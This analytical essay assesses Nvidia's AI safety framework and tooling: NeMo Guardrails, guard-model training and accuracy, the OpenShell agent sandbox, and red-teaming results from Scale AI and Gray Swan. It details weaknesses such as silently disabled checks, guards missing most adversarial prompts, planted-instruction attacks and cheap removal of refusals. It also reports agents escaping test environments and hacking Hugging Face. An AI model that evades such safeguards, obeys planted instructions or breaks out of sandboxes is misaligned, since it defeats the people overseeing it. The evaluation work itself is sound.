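In 2025, Simkin and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had no frontier models under development. In 2026, Nvidia often used the word "frontier" to describe its models. It advertises Ultra's "frontier-level reasoning" on its product page, and in its December announcement it promised "frontier accuracy" from Nemotron 4 Super and called GR00T 2 an "open frontier world action model".

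For Ultra, the test results support the older statement. Ultra leads on only two of the 35 scores Nvidia uses to compare it with other open models, one for finding information in very long texts and one for avoiding invented answers. It is often close to the leader, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, it scores 56.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scores 67.2. A model that usually trails at least one open competitor does not meet Nvidia's definition. In its marketing, Nvidia probably means that Ultra belongs to a leading group.

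GR00T 2 may be the best open model of its kind, but Nvidia's definition of a frontier model covers only general-purpose models, so leading in robotics would not qualify it. Nemotron 4 Super is harder to judge because Nvidia has not released it. If it merely equals the best models at coding and office work, it could count as a frontier model under the Seoul commitments but not under Nvidia's definition.

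The 2025 statement and the 2026 claims can both be true only because Nvidia uses "frontier" in two senses. A model that isn't frontier in the strict sense, because it doesn't lead other models, can still be very capable. What a criminal could do with its programming skill doesn't depend on its rank among AI models. On the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, Ultra scored 570 out of 600, which would have placed it between the second and third human contestants.

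The framework reserves three precautions for frontier models: stress tests, initial limits on access to the weights, and limits on retraining with Nvidia's software. Ultra could be at MR5 and still receive none of these. Nvidia could prevent this by applying all three to every general-purpose model at MR5, whether or not a competitor has a better one.

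## Guardrail software as the main safeguard

Even at MR5, Nvidia's framework leaves the choice of controls to engineers. Much of its advice on reducing risk describes tools that Nvidia publishes. The longest description covers NeMo Guardrails, which Simkin and colleagues put first among the ways to make a hazard less frequent.

Because engineers choose which guardrails to use, outsiders can't tell from the framework what protects a given model. Two teams could both report adding a guardrail, even if one team's guardrail blocks a list of forbidden words and the other's checks every message and tool call.

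### One request through NeMo Guardrails

Nvidia calls each check in the toolkit a "rail", and its *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* divides the rails into five stages. Suppose an electricity company runs an assistant that searches the company's help pages before answering and can call a tool to reschedule an engineer's visit. A customer asks to move a visit to Tuesday, asks whether there is a fee, and needlessly includes a credit card number.

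| Check | What it covers | What it can do | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | The customer's message | Block it, which ends the process, or change it | Masks the card number |
| **Retrieval** | Passages from the help pages | Drop a passage or edit it before the model receives it | Drops a page meant only for staff |
| **Dialog** | The course of the conversation | Choose a fixed reply, a tool or a free answer from the model | Has the customer confirm the new date |
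| **Execution** | What goes into and comes out of the tool | Block a call or its result | Blocks a call that has no date |
| **Output** | The draft reply | Block it or change it | Removes the engineer's private number |

The dialog check is the least obvious of these. According to Nvidia's *Guardrails Process*, it has three steps:

1. The software works out what the customer wants. The developer has written sample messages and given them short labels, such as "move visit". The software finds the samples most similar to the new message and asks the language model to produce a label.
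2. It chooses what to do next. If the developer has written a rule for that label, the software follows the rule. Otherwise it asks the model to choose, and supplies the most similar rules as examples.
3. It produces the reply. It uses a text that the developer wrote in advance, if there is one, and otherwise asks the model to write one.

The developer therefore has firm control only over the situations they anticipated. If a customer asks for something unexpected, the response depends on the model. The process can also take three model calls for one message, although a setting combines them into one.

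Nvidia's *Tool Calling* describes a newer pair of checks for tools, which run only on an experimental engine that developers have to switch on. Before a tool call reaches the company's software, one check confirms that the tool is on the developer's list and that the call has the right format. It would block a call to a tool that deletes a database if the developer had not listed that tool. But it would not stop the assistant from moving the wrong customer's visit, because that call would also have the right format.

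The other check confirms that each result the tool sends back belongs to an earlier call, but it does not examine whether the content is safe. Developers can add a check for that. *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Red Hat, which builds the toolkit into its own product, describes a service developers can use to check retrieved text or tool data.

All five kinds of check are optional. Nvidia's *Guardrail Types* lists input and output checks as the most common, and Nvidia's *NeMo Guardrails* notes that a setup without any checks forwards requests to the model. A customer who hears that a product "uses NeMo Guardrails" therefore still has to ask which checks are running.

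The developer may not know whether the guardrails are working either. If someone misspells the name of a tool check in the settings, the software by default switches to its older engine and runs neither tool check, with only a warning in the log. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 describe two similar faults that the company has now fixed. When the software couldn't interpret a guard model's answer, it counted the check as passed. It could also report a pass when the requested checks couldn't run. Other parts of the toolkit handle errors more safely. For example, the tool checks block a request they can't process.

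### How Nvidia trains its guard models

Some checks need only fixed rules, such as a pattern that recognises card numbers. Deciding whether a request is harmful takes more judgement, so developers use a guard model, a separate model that classifies text or images as safe or unsafe. Nvidia makes its guard models by further training existing language models on labelled examples.

The examples come from a series of datasets that Nvidia began under the name Aegis. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and Sreedhar, 2025) describes 34,248 samples of exchanges between people and language models, with hazards sorted into 12 main categories and 9 narrower ones. People labelled the data, and a "jury" of several language models helped to assess the responses.

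Those samples were in English, and language models are more likely to give unsafe answers in other languages. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, therefore expanded the dataset to 386,661 samples in nine languages without using human labellers. Their process has four steps:

1. A language model picks out the examples that depend on a particular culture. A question about robbing a house is the same everywhere, but an ethnic joke is not.
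2. Another model rewrites the culture-dependent examples for the target country, for instance by replacing the group that is the target of the joke.
3. Google Translate translates the text.
4. Filters remove examples whose safety label or meaning has changed along the way.

Joshi and colleagues had to process harmful text to make safety data. They chose the rewriting model and the translation service partly because neither refuses to process such text, whereas a model with stronger safety training might have.

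A rewritten example stays in the dataset only if most models on a jury give it the same label as the original. This filter removes mistakes, but it also removes examples that the jury misjudges, which may be the ones a new guard could learn the most from. One member of the jury was Nvidia's previous guard model, so the new guard may have inherited some of its blind spots.

Joshi and colleagues used this data to train an 8-billion-parameter guard model based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Across eight multilingual scores, it did 31 percent better on average than Nvidia's previous guard model, which had no dedicated training in other languages, and about 1.3 percent better than the strongest competitor. Two of the eight scores came from the project's own test data.

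Developers often also need a guard to enforce their own rules. A bank might forbid its assistant from giving investment advice, which a general safety filter would allow. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a small guard that applies whatever written policy the developer supplies.

Nvidia's current guard, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, combines these abilities and also checks images. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team started from Google's Gemma 3 and trained it on the multilingual dataset, new labelled images, ordinary documents, policy examples and artificial examples of rare harms. Almost all the images were real photographs or plain text, because older datasets relied on artificial images that were often blurry. Each image example was labelled by one person and then checked for errors, and a tenth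 of the labels were audited.

The guard receives a user's message, along with any image, assistant reply, or developer policy. It labels the message and the reply as safe or unsafe and can name the categories they violate. A developer can also have it write a short explanation before it gives the labels, which helps staff review a decision but takes longer.

The guard's default list has 24 categories, from violence to economic harm. Three of the framework's four frontier hazards have at least a rough match in the categories for malware, for manipulation and political misinformation, and for identity hate. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have no category of their own. The guard might still flag a request about nerve gas as criminal planning or under "guns and illegal weapons", and a developer could write a policy about such weapons. But the guard's average scores don't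 show how well it would recognise requests about these weapons, where a miss could do the most damage.

### How much harmful material the guards catch

Developers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score. This combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful messages that the guard flags. Suppose 100 messages out of 1,000 are harmful. If a guard flags 100 messages and is right about 80 of them, its precision and recall are both 80 percent, and its F1 score is 0.80. A perfect guard would score 1.

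Singh and colleagues compare the current guard with the best available competitor on each kind of task:

| Task | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests with text and images** | 0.81 | 0.68 (Gemma 3 4B) |
| **Text requests** | 0.85 | 0.89 (Qwen3Guard) |
| **Text replies** | 0.83 | 0.86 (Qwen3Guard) |
| **Requests in many languages** | 0.854 | 0.853 (Qwen3Guard) |
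| **Replies in many languages** | 0.847 | 0.817 (Qwen3Guard) |
| **Rules supplied by the developer** | 0.85 | 0.83 (Granite Guardian 3.3) |

Nvidia's guard has a large advantage with images. On text, it is slightly behind Qwen3Guard, a text-only guard from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singh and colleagues present their guard as a compromise that gives up a little accuracy to cover more kinds of material, and the scores support that description.

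The lead on multilingual replies is less convincing. Singh and colleagues calculate it from three scores, two of which come from tests built on Nvidia's own Aegis data, and the guard was trained on the same family of data. On the remaining test, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard scores 0.78 to the guard's 0.75.

Nvidia trained the guard explicitly on twelve languages: English, Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Thai. Brazilian Portuguese, which Nemotron 3 Ultra supports, is not on the list. This may not matter much, because Russian and Vietnamese are not on the list either, and the guard did about as well in them as in English.

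The results vary far more between tests than between languages. The guard caught 94 percent of the harmful requests on one multilingual test, Aya Red Teaming, but only 56 percent on another, XSafety, where Qwen3Guard caught 51 percent. A single accuracy figure for a guard therefore means little unless the test resembles the messages the guard will receive.

Independent results for an earlier Nvidia guard are much worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guards on 1,445 prompts, many of them written to get past a filter. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter guard classified 60.7 percent correctly, compared with 85.3 percent for a Qwen3Guard model of the same size. Both let through about 90 percent of the harmless prompts, but Nvidia's guard missed 55 percent of the harmful ones. Even Qwen3Guard, the most accurate guard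 in the comparison, missed 18 percent.

Nvidia's current guard came out after that comparison, and it may be better. It comes within 0.04 of Qwen3Guard on Nvidia's text tests, but those tests may also be easier. An outside group would have to run both guards on the same adversarial prompts to settle this.

The comparison also shows why the choice of guard matters. Simkin and colleagues name Nvidia's Aegis and Meta's Llama Guard as options for content safety in NeMo Guardrails. The Llama Guard models in the comparison caught between 4.5 and 21.8 percent of harmful prompts. A team that installed one of them would have followed the framework's suggestion and still stopped very few determined users. Nvidia could fix this without prescribing a product by requiring any guard a team relies on to catch a minimum share of harmful prompts in a current test.

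These figures also matter for the hazard score. In the framework's disinformation example, a prompt filter has to reduce the hazard's probability from high to very low. A filter that misses more than half of deliberate attempts could not justify that reduction.

### False alarms and delay

A guard that blocks too much is also a problem, because developers may weaken it or switch it off. Singh and colleagues tested their guard on harmless images from three collections. It wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of educational diagrams, 3 percent of questions from university subjects and 6 percent of scanned documents. Its average of 3 percent is close to Llama Guard 4's 2.6 percent, but Llama Guard 4 flagged only 1.5 percent of the documents. Singh and colleagues think their guard wrongly flags documents because they resemble private records.

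Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most requests are harmless. If 10 of 10,000 requests to a service were harmful and the guard wrongly flagged 3 percent of the rest, it would produce about 300 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. At least 96 percent of the requests it blocked would be harmless. An insurer that used the guard on 10,000 scanned forms a day could expect about 600 false alarms a day at the 6 percent rate.

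The delay is small by comparison. On one Nvidia H100 processor handling one request at a time, the guard took about 33 milliseconds for a text request with a custom policy and 76 milliseconds for a request with an image. Llama Guard 4 took 44 and 118 milliseconds. Checking both the request and the reply would add about 66 milliseconds to a text exchange, which a person would hardly notice, and about 13 seconds to a 200-turn agent task. Having the guard write explanations takes longer and did not reliably make its verdicts more accurate.

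Since version 0.22.0, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails has been able to hide part of this delay by running the input checks while the main model prepares its answer.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), an independent project, aimed for a check that took less than 100 milliseconds in a working product. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet that limit because each request had to travel to another company's servers. Some small models that ran locally rejected attacks about as well as larger ones, but they blocked far more legitimate requests. The project preferred a model with 30 billion parameters, more than seven times the size of Nvidia's current guard. This doesn't prove that Nvidia's guard would block too many legitimate requests in that product, but it is a good reason for developers to measure false alarms on real traffic before relying on a small model.

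### Scanning, filtering and watermarks

Nvidia's other tools are used at different points in a model's life. Garak, a scanner used before release, tries a large collection of known attacks on a model and reports which ones succeed. Volunteers keep adding to the collection, and a team can repeat the scan whenever the model changes. A good result shows only that the model resisted those known attacks, so Nvidia also has people look for new ones and test each part of a guardrail separately.

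In a post on making open models safer, Nvidia reports that extra training raised a model's garak score from 56 to 63 percent. The score is the share of tests on which the model does better than average. It can show that training helped, but customers can't tell from it how often an attack would work. Nvidia writes in the same post that "there is always residual risk" after training, and gives this as the reason for adding guardrails when the model is in use.

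NeMo Evaluator runs benchmarks on each new version of a model, so a team can tell whether an update has made the model worse. Simkin and colleagues point out that an average score doesn't reliably show where a model is weak. Nvidia therefore also uses software from QuantPi for closer analysis, and uses other models to add noise to the test data to see whether the results hold up.

Before training, Nvidia uses classifiers to label data and remove unrealistic or noisy examples. It also removes near-duplicates, because a model is more likely to memorise text, including private information, that appears repeatedly in its training data. Another tool, NeMo Curator, records where data came from and which filters a team applied, so that someone can later check the work.

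The effects of filtering remain in the weights that people download, but Simkin and colleagues write little about filtering out dangerous knowledge. They say that Nvidia excludes examples that could make misuse more likely, but the only kind they name is known images of child sexual abuse. They don't mention removing texts that could help someone build a weapon.

A hidden watermark could let a platform trace an image or text to a particular version of a model. Simkin and colleagues say that developers "may" use several open-source tools for this, but don't commit Nvidia to any of them. The software that runs the model adds the watermark while the model generates its output, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can usually choose software that doesn't add one.

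### Runtime controls for agents

Most of these tools examine words and images. An agent can also do harm through actions, such as copying files or logging in to other computers, and in September 2026 Nvidia launched a separate set of controls for this, the Open Agent Safety Platform. In its announcement, Nvidia (2026) cites recent reports from several AI companies that their agents had escaped from test environments and reached systems they should not have been able to access. It concludes that agents need security controls independent of the model, much as a web browser isolates each page instead of trusting the page's code.

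The central program, OpenShell, treats every agent as untrusted. Nvidia (2026) describes four components:

- **The sandbox** isolates the agent and limits which files and processes it can use.
- **The supervisor** runs outside the sandbox. It checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy and controls its access to passwords and other credentials.
- **The gateway** creates and manages the sandboxes and their policies.
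- **The policy prover** checks mathematically that a policy does not grant more access than the organisation allows.

Another product, Sentry, monitors agents from a separate Nvidia processor that handles the computer's network traffic. According to Nvidia, it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of a violation. The separate hardware is meant to keep Sentry working even if an agent interferes with the main computer. Sentry also gives customers another reason to buy Nvidia's equipment, although OpenShell is open source.

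These controls are a firmer barrier to forbidden actions than a guard model, which estimates whether a message is harmful and is sometimes wrong. If the electricity company's policy gives the assistant no access to the payroll server, the supervisor should block every attempt to reach it, even if a persuasive message led to the attempt. But the supervisor can't detect mistakes in permitted actions, so an assistant with permission to reschedule visits could still reschedule the wrong one.

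CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that OpenShell could have prevented OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face. That is plausible only if someone had written a policy blocking the access the agents used. Nvidia also told CBS News that more than 100 organisations were using OpenShell, but that figure measures interest in the platform rather than how well it works.

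The framework's preliminary assessment scores a product's autonomy without considering its tools. OpenShell partly makes up for this weakness, because a team writing an OpenShell policy would have to list exactly which tools and data its agent could reach. Nvidia could add that list to the assessment.

### The option to leave the guardrails off

The main objection to Nvidia's approach is that the company can't make anyone use these tools. A person can download Ultra and run it without them, and Ultra's permissive licence apparently doesn't forbid this. The objection is strongest for the hazards the framework was written to address, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack has good reason to leave the guardrails off.

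Parts of Nvidia's framework could answer this criticism. It recommends safeguards at several points, so that if one fails, the others still work. Developers can update a guardrail for a new threat without retraining the model. Nvidia also gives its guardrail tools away, so companies that build on Nemotron don't have to develop their own.

This reply holds for companies that offer a model to other people. The electricity company wants its assistant to behave, controls the computer it runs on, and can stop customers from removing the checks. It could lose customers if the assistant insulted them or leaked their data, so it has a motive to install guardrails and keep them current. Separate software is better for such a company than safety training alone, because the company can add a check within days and adjust it to its own rules. Red Hat builds the toolkit into its products, and Nvidia names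 Cisco, CrowdStrike and Trend Micro among the security companies integrating its safety tools. These integrations should make the tools easier for ordinary businesses to adopt.

Even for these companies, layers add less protection if they share weaknesses. Suppose an input check misses 20 percent of harmful requests and an output check misses 20 percent of the harmful replies that follow. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4 percent would get past both. If both checks used the same guard model, their mistakes would probably overlap, and the figure could be close to 20 percent. Nvidia's current guard can do both jobs, which is convenient but makes this overlap more likely. A careful developer would use guards from two companies, or combine a guard with fixed rules like those in OpenShell.

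The reply is weaker for developers who are careless or short of money. They don't want to cause harm, but they may skip guardrails because a model runs without them and a guard takes extra computing power. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, while the guard uses 4 billion. Checking everything that Lightning receives and writes could therefore add a good deal to the computing power needed, which is a drawback for a small model that Nvidia promotes for cheap, routine steps.

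Nvidia could help these developers by packaging Nemotron with input and output checks already running. It currently offers guard models in separate containers, which developers have to find and connect. If the checks were on by default, developers would have to remove them, and many would not bother.

Different defaults would not stop people who download a model to misuse it. Better guard models or faster updates would not help either, because these people would not install them. The only safeguards Nvidia can ship with the weights against such people are the omission of dangerous knowledge from the training data and the model's tendency to refuse.

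## Safety tests of Nemotron models

If someone runs Nemotron without the guardrails, the model itself is the only remaining barrier to misuse. The risk then depends on how readily it refuses dangerous requests and how much it could help if it didn't refuse. Developers measure both mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

### The ten benchmarks in the framework

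Simkin and colleagues list ten public benchmarks that could reveal dangerous abilities or biased and false output:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Hazard it could bear on |
|---|---|---|
| **TruthfulQA** | Whether a model repeats common false beliefs | Manipulation |
| **FEVER** | Whether a model can check a claim against evidence | Manipulation |
| **GLUE** | General understanding of language | Manipulation |
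| **BBQ** | Whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people | Discrimination |
| **BOLD** | Bias in text that a model writes freely | Discrimination |
| **WMDP** | Knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks | Weapons; cyber offence |
| **MBPP** | Ability to write short programs | Cyber offence, if adapted |
| **MoleculeNet** | Ability to predict the properties of molecules | Toxic compounds, if adapted |
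| **ARC** | Ability to answer school science questions | Unintended abilities, if adapted |
| **AILuminate** | Several aspects of safety, including fairness and resistance to adversarial inputs | Several |

The benchmarks for manipulation measure the hazard poorly. TruthfulQA can show that a model repeats popular myths, but a propagandist wants a model that writes convincing lies on request, and a model that answers the benchmark's questions correctly can still do that. GLUE is even less suitable because a high score means that the model understands language well, which would make it more useful to a propagandist.

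WMDP is the only benchmark on the list that mainly tests hazardous knowledge. Simkin and colleagues call it a "proxy evaluation", which is fair, because it consists of multiple-choice questions. A model could recognise the right answers and still be unable to guide someone through laboratory work. A low score is more informative than a high one, although an agent with web access could look up some of what the model doesn't know.

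Simkin and colleagues admit that "not many" public benchmarks directly target frontier risks, and suggest repurposing or combining existing ones. For example, MBPP would need changes before it could test for malicious code. Each adaptation would effectively be a new test that somebody has to build. Simkin and colleagues also accept that benchmarks go out of date and can miss failures that arise only in particular situations.

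The framework sets no pass mark for any of the ten and does not explain how to turn a result into a hazard score. Each team therefore has to decide whether biased answers to 10 percent of BBQ's questions count as a low or a high frequency.

### Guidance for businesses from Nvidia and Microsoft

Nvidia's newer work on testing is mostly for its customers. In October 2026 it published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise* with Microsoft. Microsoft's announcement, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), describes it as a shared taxonomy of risks, with evaluations and controls. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the guidance urges organisations to verify where a model came from before they test it, and to add their own safety controls. Checking the source first is sensible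 because published results for a genuine model may not hold for an altered copy.

The taxonomy covers cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias, according to Techkoll's *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of Nvidia's own announcements. These categories overlap only partly with the frontier hazards in the 2025 framework:

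| Frontier hazard in the framework | Closest category in the new taxonomy |
|---|---|
| **Cyber offence** | Cybersecurity |
| **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** | None of its own; probably content |
| **Persuasion and manipulation** | Content; interaction between people and AI |
| **Discrimination at scale** | Bias |

Even the match for cyber offence is uncertain, because a business worries mainly that someone will attack its own systems through the model, while the framework covers the use of the model to attack others.

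The five categories look like a list of business risks, and an outside classification supports that interpretation. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behavior, sorts its tests into nine areas. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias as "general risks", which is almost exactly the Nvidia and Microsoft list. It lists chemical risks, biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as "catastrophic risks".

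But Scale AI, which sells training data and AI services, treats help with weapons and attacks as one of the taxonomy's risk areas. The guidance is therefore best understood as a guide to business risk that also covers some catastrophic misuse.

There is no sign that Nvidia intends the guidance to replace the 2025 framework. Neither Techkoll's summary nor Scale AI's posts mention the older document, although Scale AI calls the new set of categories the "Enterprise Model Risk Management framework", which could cause confusion. The 2025 framework also has a different purpose, since it describes what Nvidia's teams should do before they release a product, while the guidance helps customers decide what to do with a model that is already available.

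### Model Risk Bench

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia followed the guidance with Model Risk Bench, an open collection of tests and tools. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a cycle in which a business compares models' abilities and risks, trains the chosen model further to reduce specific risks, and tests it again to see whether the training worked. The second test is important because training can have side effects, such as making the model start refusing harmless requests.

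Several companies contributed:

- **Microsoft** developed the taxonomy and the advice on evaluation with Nvidia.
- **Cisco** supplied models and tools for code security, checks on tool calls, protection of personal information, tracing a model's origin, and content safety.
- **Alice** supplied seven open datasets based on real attacks.
- **Gray Swan** supplied a dozen tests.
- **Goodfire** is working with Nvidia on monitors that look for harmful intent in a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
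- **Scale AI** built new tests for risks that had no public one.

Goodfire's monitor could catch a harmful request that the model fails to refuse, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the monitor, just as they can run it without a guardrail.

Techkoll and IT之家 report no Nemotron scores from the suite. Comparable scores for Nemotron and its rivals may come from Artificial Analysis, the company behind the intelligence index, which has used parts of the taxonomy in a new Safety Index. The Safety Index applies the same tests to open and closed models, starting with cybersecurity and harmful content. Artificial Analysis publishes results for businesses and sends private reports to the model builders. A public ranking would put some commercial pressure on Nvidia, which the framework does not do because it has no pass marks.

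### Scale AI's experiment

The most detailed results in the December announcements come from Scale AI, which tested three Nemotron models and trained two of them further. Scale AI is not a neutral judge, because it works with Nvidia, built the tests, supplied much of the training data and measured the improvement. *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) also uses the results to advertise Scale Post-Training, the company's service for customising open models.

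The experiment is well designed, though. A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so Scale AI paired each kind of request that a model should refuse with a similar one that it should fulfil. In its example, an analyst at a defense agency uses a model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst first asks for a summary of public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, which is ordinary work. The analyst then asks for a way to cause such an accident, presenting the request as a training exercise. No company filters the requests, so the model has to tell them apart.

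Scale AI chose four risks where open models did badly or no public test existed. In the table, "reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers. Users can switch reasoning on or off.

| Measure | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial misuse:** risk score, reasoning on (lower is better) | Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| **Adversarial misuse:** risk score, reasoning off (lower is better) | Lightning | 56.4 | 38.1 |
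| **Adversarial misuse:** over-refusal score, reasoning on (lower is better) | Lightning | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| **Profiling:** improper requests declined | Bolt 74B | 8% | 59% |
| **Profiling:** lawful versions completed | Bolt 74B | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| **Wasted tokens:** planted instructions ignored | Bolt 74B | 47% | 93% |
| **Overreliance:** missing fact pointed out, reasoning on | Lightning | 86% | Not reported |
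| **Overreliance:** missing fact pointed out, reasoning off | Lightning | 37% | Not reported |

**Adversarial misuse** means getting help with something dangerous, such as a weapon or an attack, often by disguising the request. Scale AI measured it with FORTRESS, its benchmark for national security and public safety, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. Scale AI trained Lightning on examples of dangerous, borderline and harmless requests written by its own red team, then used artificial examples and a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another.

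With reasoning on, the first stage cut the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals of harmless requests. The later stages cut the risk score by another 5.5 points but raised the over-refusal score by more than half. A customer that mostly handles sensitive but legitimate questions, such as a chemical safety agency, might reasonably stop after the first stage. Lightning's accuracy on the GPQA science questions did not drop.

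Reasoning lowered Lightning's risk score more than the training did. With reasoning off, the score was 38.1 after the training, compared with 25.8 with reasoning on and no extra training. This is a problem because Nvidia promotes Lightning for fast, routine steps, and developers who want speed have a good reason to switch reasoning off. A safety score for Lightning is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports whether reasoning was on.

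Scale AI claims that the trained Lightning does better on FORTRESS than many leading models, including closed ones. That comparison favors Lightning, because Scale AI wrote the benchmark and had trained the model for this kind of test. It is fairer to compare models without that training. According to Scale AI, Lightning and Super VL, as Nvidia released them, give fewer harmful responses than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, two comparable Chinese open models.

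**Profiling** means sorting people by traits that a model guesses, such as religion or national origin. An example is marking the job candidates who are probably foreign-born, as opposed to ranking candidates by interview score. Scale AI wrote 260 requests for profiling and paired each with a lawful version that leaves the profiling out. It also included legitimate tasks that only look like profiling, and tested whether changing a name or school in an otherwise identical file changed the model's decision.

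Bolt's improvement from 8 to 59 percent carried over to tenant screening and enforcement, which were not in its training data. It declined 54 percent of the profiling requests in those areas. The training made Bolt refuse slightly more harmless requests on one benchmark and leave slightly more questions unanswered on another, but its ability to follow instructions stayed about the same. The trained model still failed to decline 41 percent of improper requests on the first try, so an employer could not rely on it to keep its hiring lawful.

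This training took 27 hours of processor time, worth about $186, not counting the much larger cost of staff and of writing the test. The computing cost is too small to explain why Nvidia released Bolt in a form that declined only 8 percent of these requests. Nvidia may prefer to let customers set their own rules, since laws on the use of personal data differ between countries. But customers who don't think to test for profiling will end up using the version without this training.

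In an **excessive token generation** attack, an attacker runs up someone's bill by hiding instructions in an email or support ticket that make a model produce a lot of useless text. After training, Bolt ignored nearly all such instructions, with no loss of general ability. Scale AI reports that the cost of running it fell by more than 70 percent.

**Overreliance** happens when people trust an answer more than they should. Scale AI tested whether Lightning points out a missing fact or guesses. Scale AI published no result for the model after training and wrote only that more training would aim to close the gap between 37 and 86 percent. The experiment therefore measured four risks but showed improvement on only three.

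Only adversarial misuse is close to the catastrophic hazards in Nvidia's framework. The other risks matter to an employer or to whoever pays for the computing. All the improved scores came from copies that Scale AI modified, not from the versions of Lightning and Bolt that Nvidia published in August and October.

### A challenge open to human attackers

FORTRESS uses the same prompts for every model. Human attackers are a harder test because they can change their approach when a request fails. Gray Swan runs competitions in which members of the public try to make anonymous models misbehave, and it awards prizes to those who succeed. Its challenge of 16–27 November 2026 had 4,508 participants, who sent about 5.7 million messages.

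Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of the 24 ranked models to break:

| | Successful attacks per attempt |
|---|---|
| **Nemotron 3.5 Super VL** (easiest) | 11.4% |
| **All attempts in the challenge** | 2.8% |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** (hardest) | 0.3% |

A difference this large matters to an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would break Super VL about 70 percent of the time and GPT-6.1 Terra about 3 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because attackers learn from failures and some goals are harder than others. Breaking a model also took some skill, as only about a quarter of the participants broke any model.

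This result and Scale AI's finding that Super VL gives fewer harmful responses than comparable open models can both be true, because the tests differed. Scale AI compared Super VL with two other open models on fixed prompts, while Gray Swan ranked it against a group that included leading closed models and had people search for any attack that worked. Filters on the developers' servers may also protect the closed models and explain part of the gap, but the gap would still matter to an attacker choosing which model to misuse.

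Gray Swan also has commercial interests, since it sells protection and gains if ordinary models look weak. It contributes to Model Risk Bench, and on 2 December it added prompt-injection results for a version of Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently one it had made safer itself. But its interest in making models look weak applies to all 24 models and does not explain why Nemotron came last. Of the outside results, this one deserves the most weight as a measure of how well Nemotron's refusals hold up against determined people.

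### Tests of refusal and tests of ability

Scale AI's experiment and Gray Swan's challenge test whether a model will answer, not how much Nemotron could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A test of ability would use a model that does answer and measure whether its help makes a difference. Nvidia's model cards for Ultra and Lightning don't include such a test either.

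Gray Swan has two benchmarks, one for chemical misuse and one for biological misuse, that measure how well a model's safeguards resist people seeking help with weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, fails in 1.4 percent of attempts on the chemical benchmark and 2.9 percent on the biological one. A model with a low failure rate could still know a great deal about weapons but reliably refuse to discuss them.

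Reliable refusals can be enough for a closed model, because the developer controls every copy, but ability matters more for an open-weight model. Super VL's weak refusals would do little harm in the area of weapons if the model contained no useful information about them. If it contained a lot, stronger refusals would protect only against people who don't retrain it. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth without a test of the model's ability.

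Ultra's results in programming and science are only a rough guide to how much harm it could help people do. A model may have learned a lot of chemistry from data that left out the most dangerous details, or it may be weak overall but still have learned something dangerous.

### Why further training can undo safety training

Safety training changes the same weights as other training, making refusal the most likely response to certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it is more likely to answer than refuse. The file doesn't distinguish the weights that matter for safety from the rest, so a developer can't lock them separately.

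Training a model to refuse also leaves most of its underlying knowledge in place. Scale AI's results are consistent with this, since Lightning refused many more dangerous requests after training while its science score stayed level. If training can add refusals without reducing ability, it can probably remove them without reducing ability either. The $186 bill for Bolt also suggests that changing how often a model refuses can be cheap. However, Scale AI did not try to remove refusals, and that could cost a different amount.

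Before the current Nemotron models existed, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote in *public safety*, part of a longer report, that strategies that reduce risk in closed models "do not reliably work" on models with widely available weights. NTIA thought that a developer might do better by weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before releasing it, but added that researchers knew little about how well different safeguards work. WMDP could be most useful to Nvidia here, because researchers also use the benchmark to check whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge. For a downloadable model, that matters more than whether it has learned to withhold the knowledge.

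A developer can also measure the worst case directly by making a model as dangerous as possible under controlled conditions before deciding whether to publish it. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described such a test of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. OpenAI trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared them with other open and closed models. The copies still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk.

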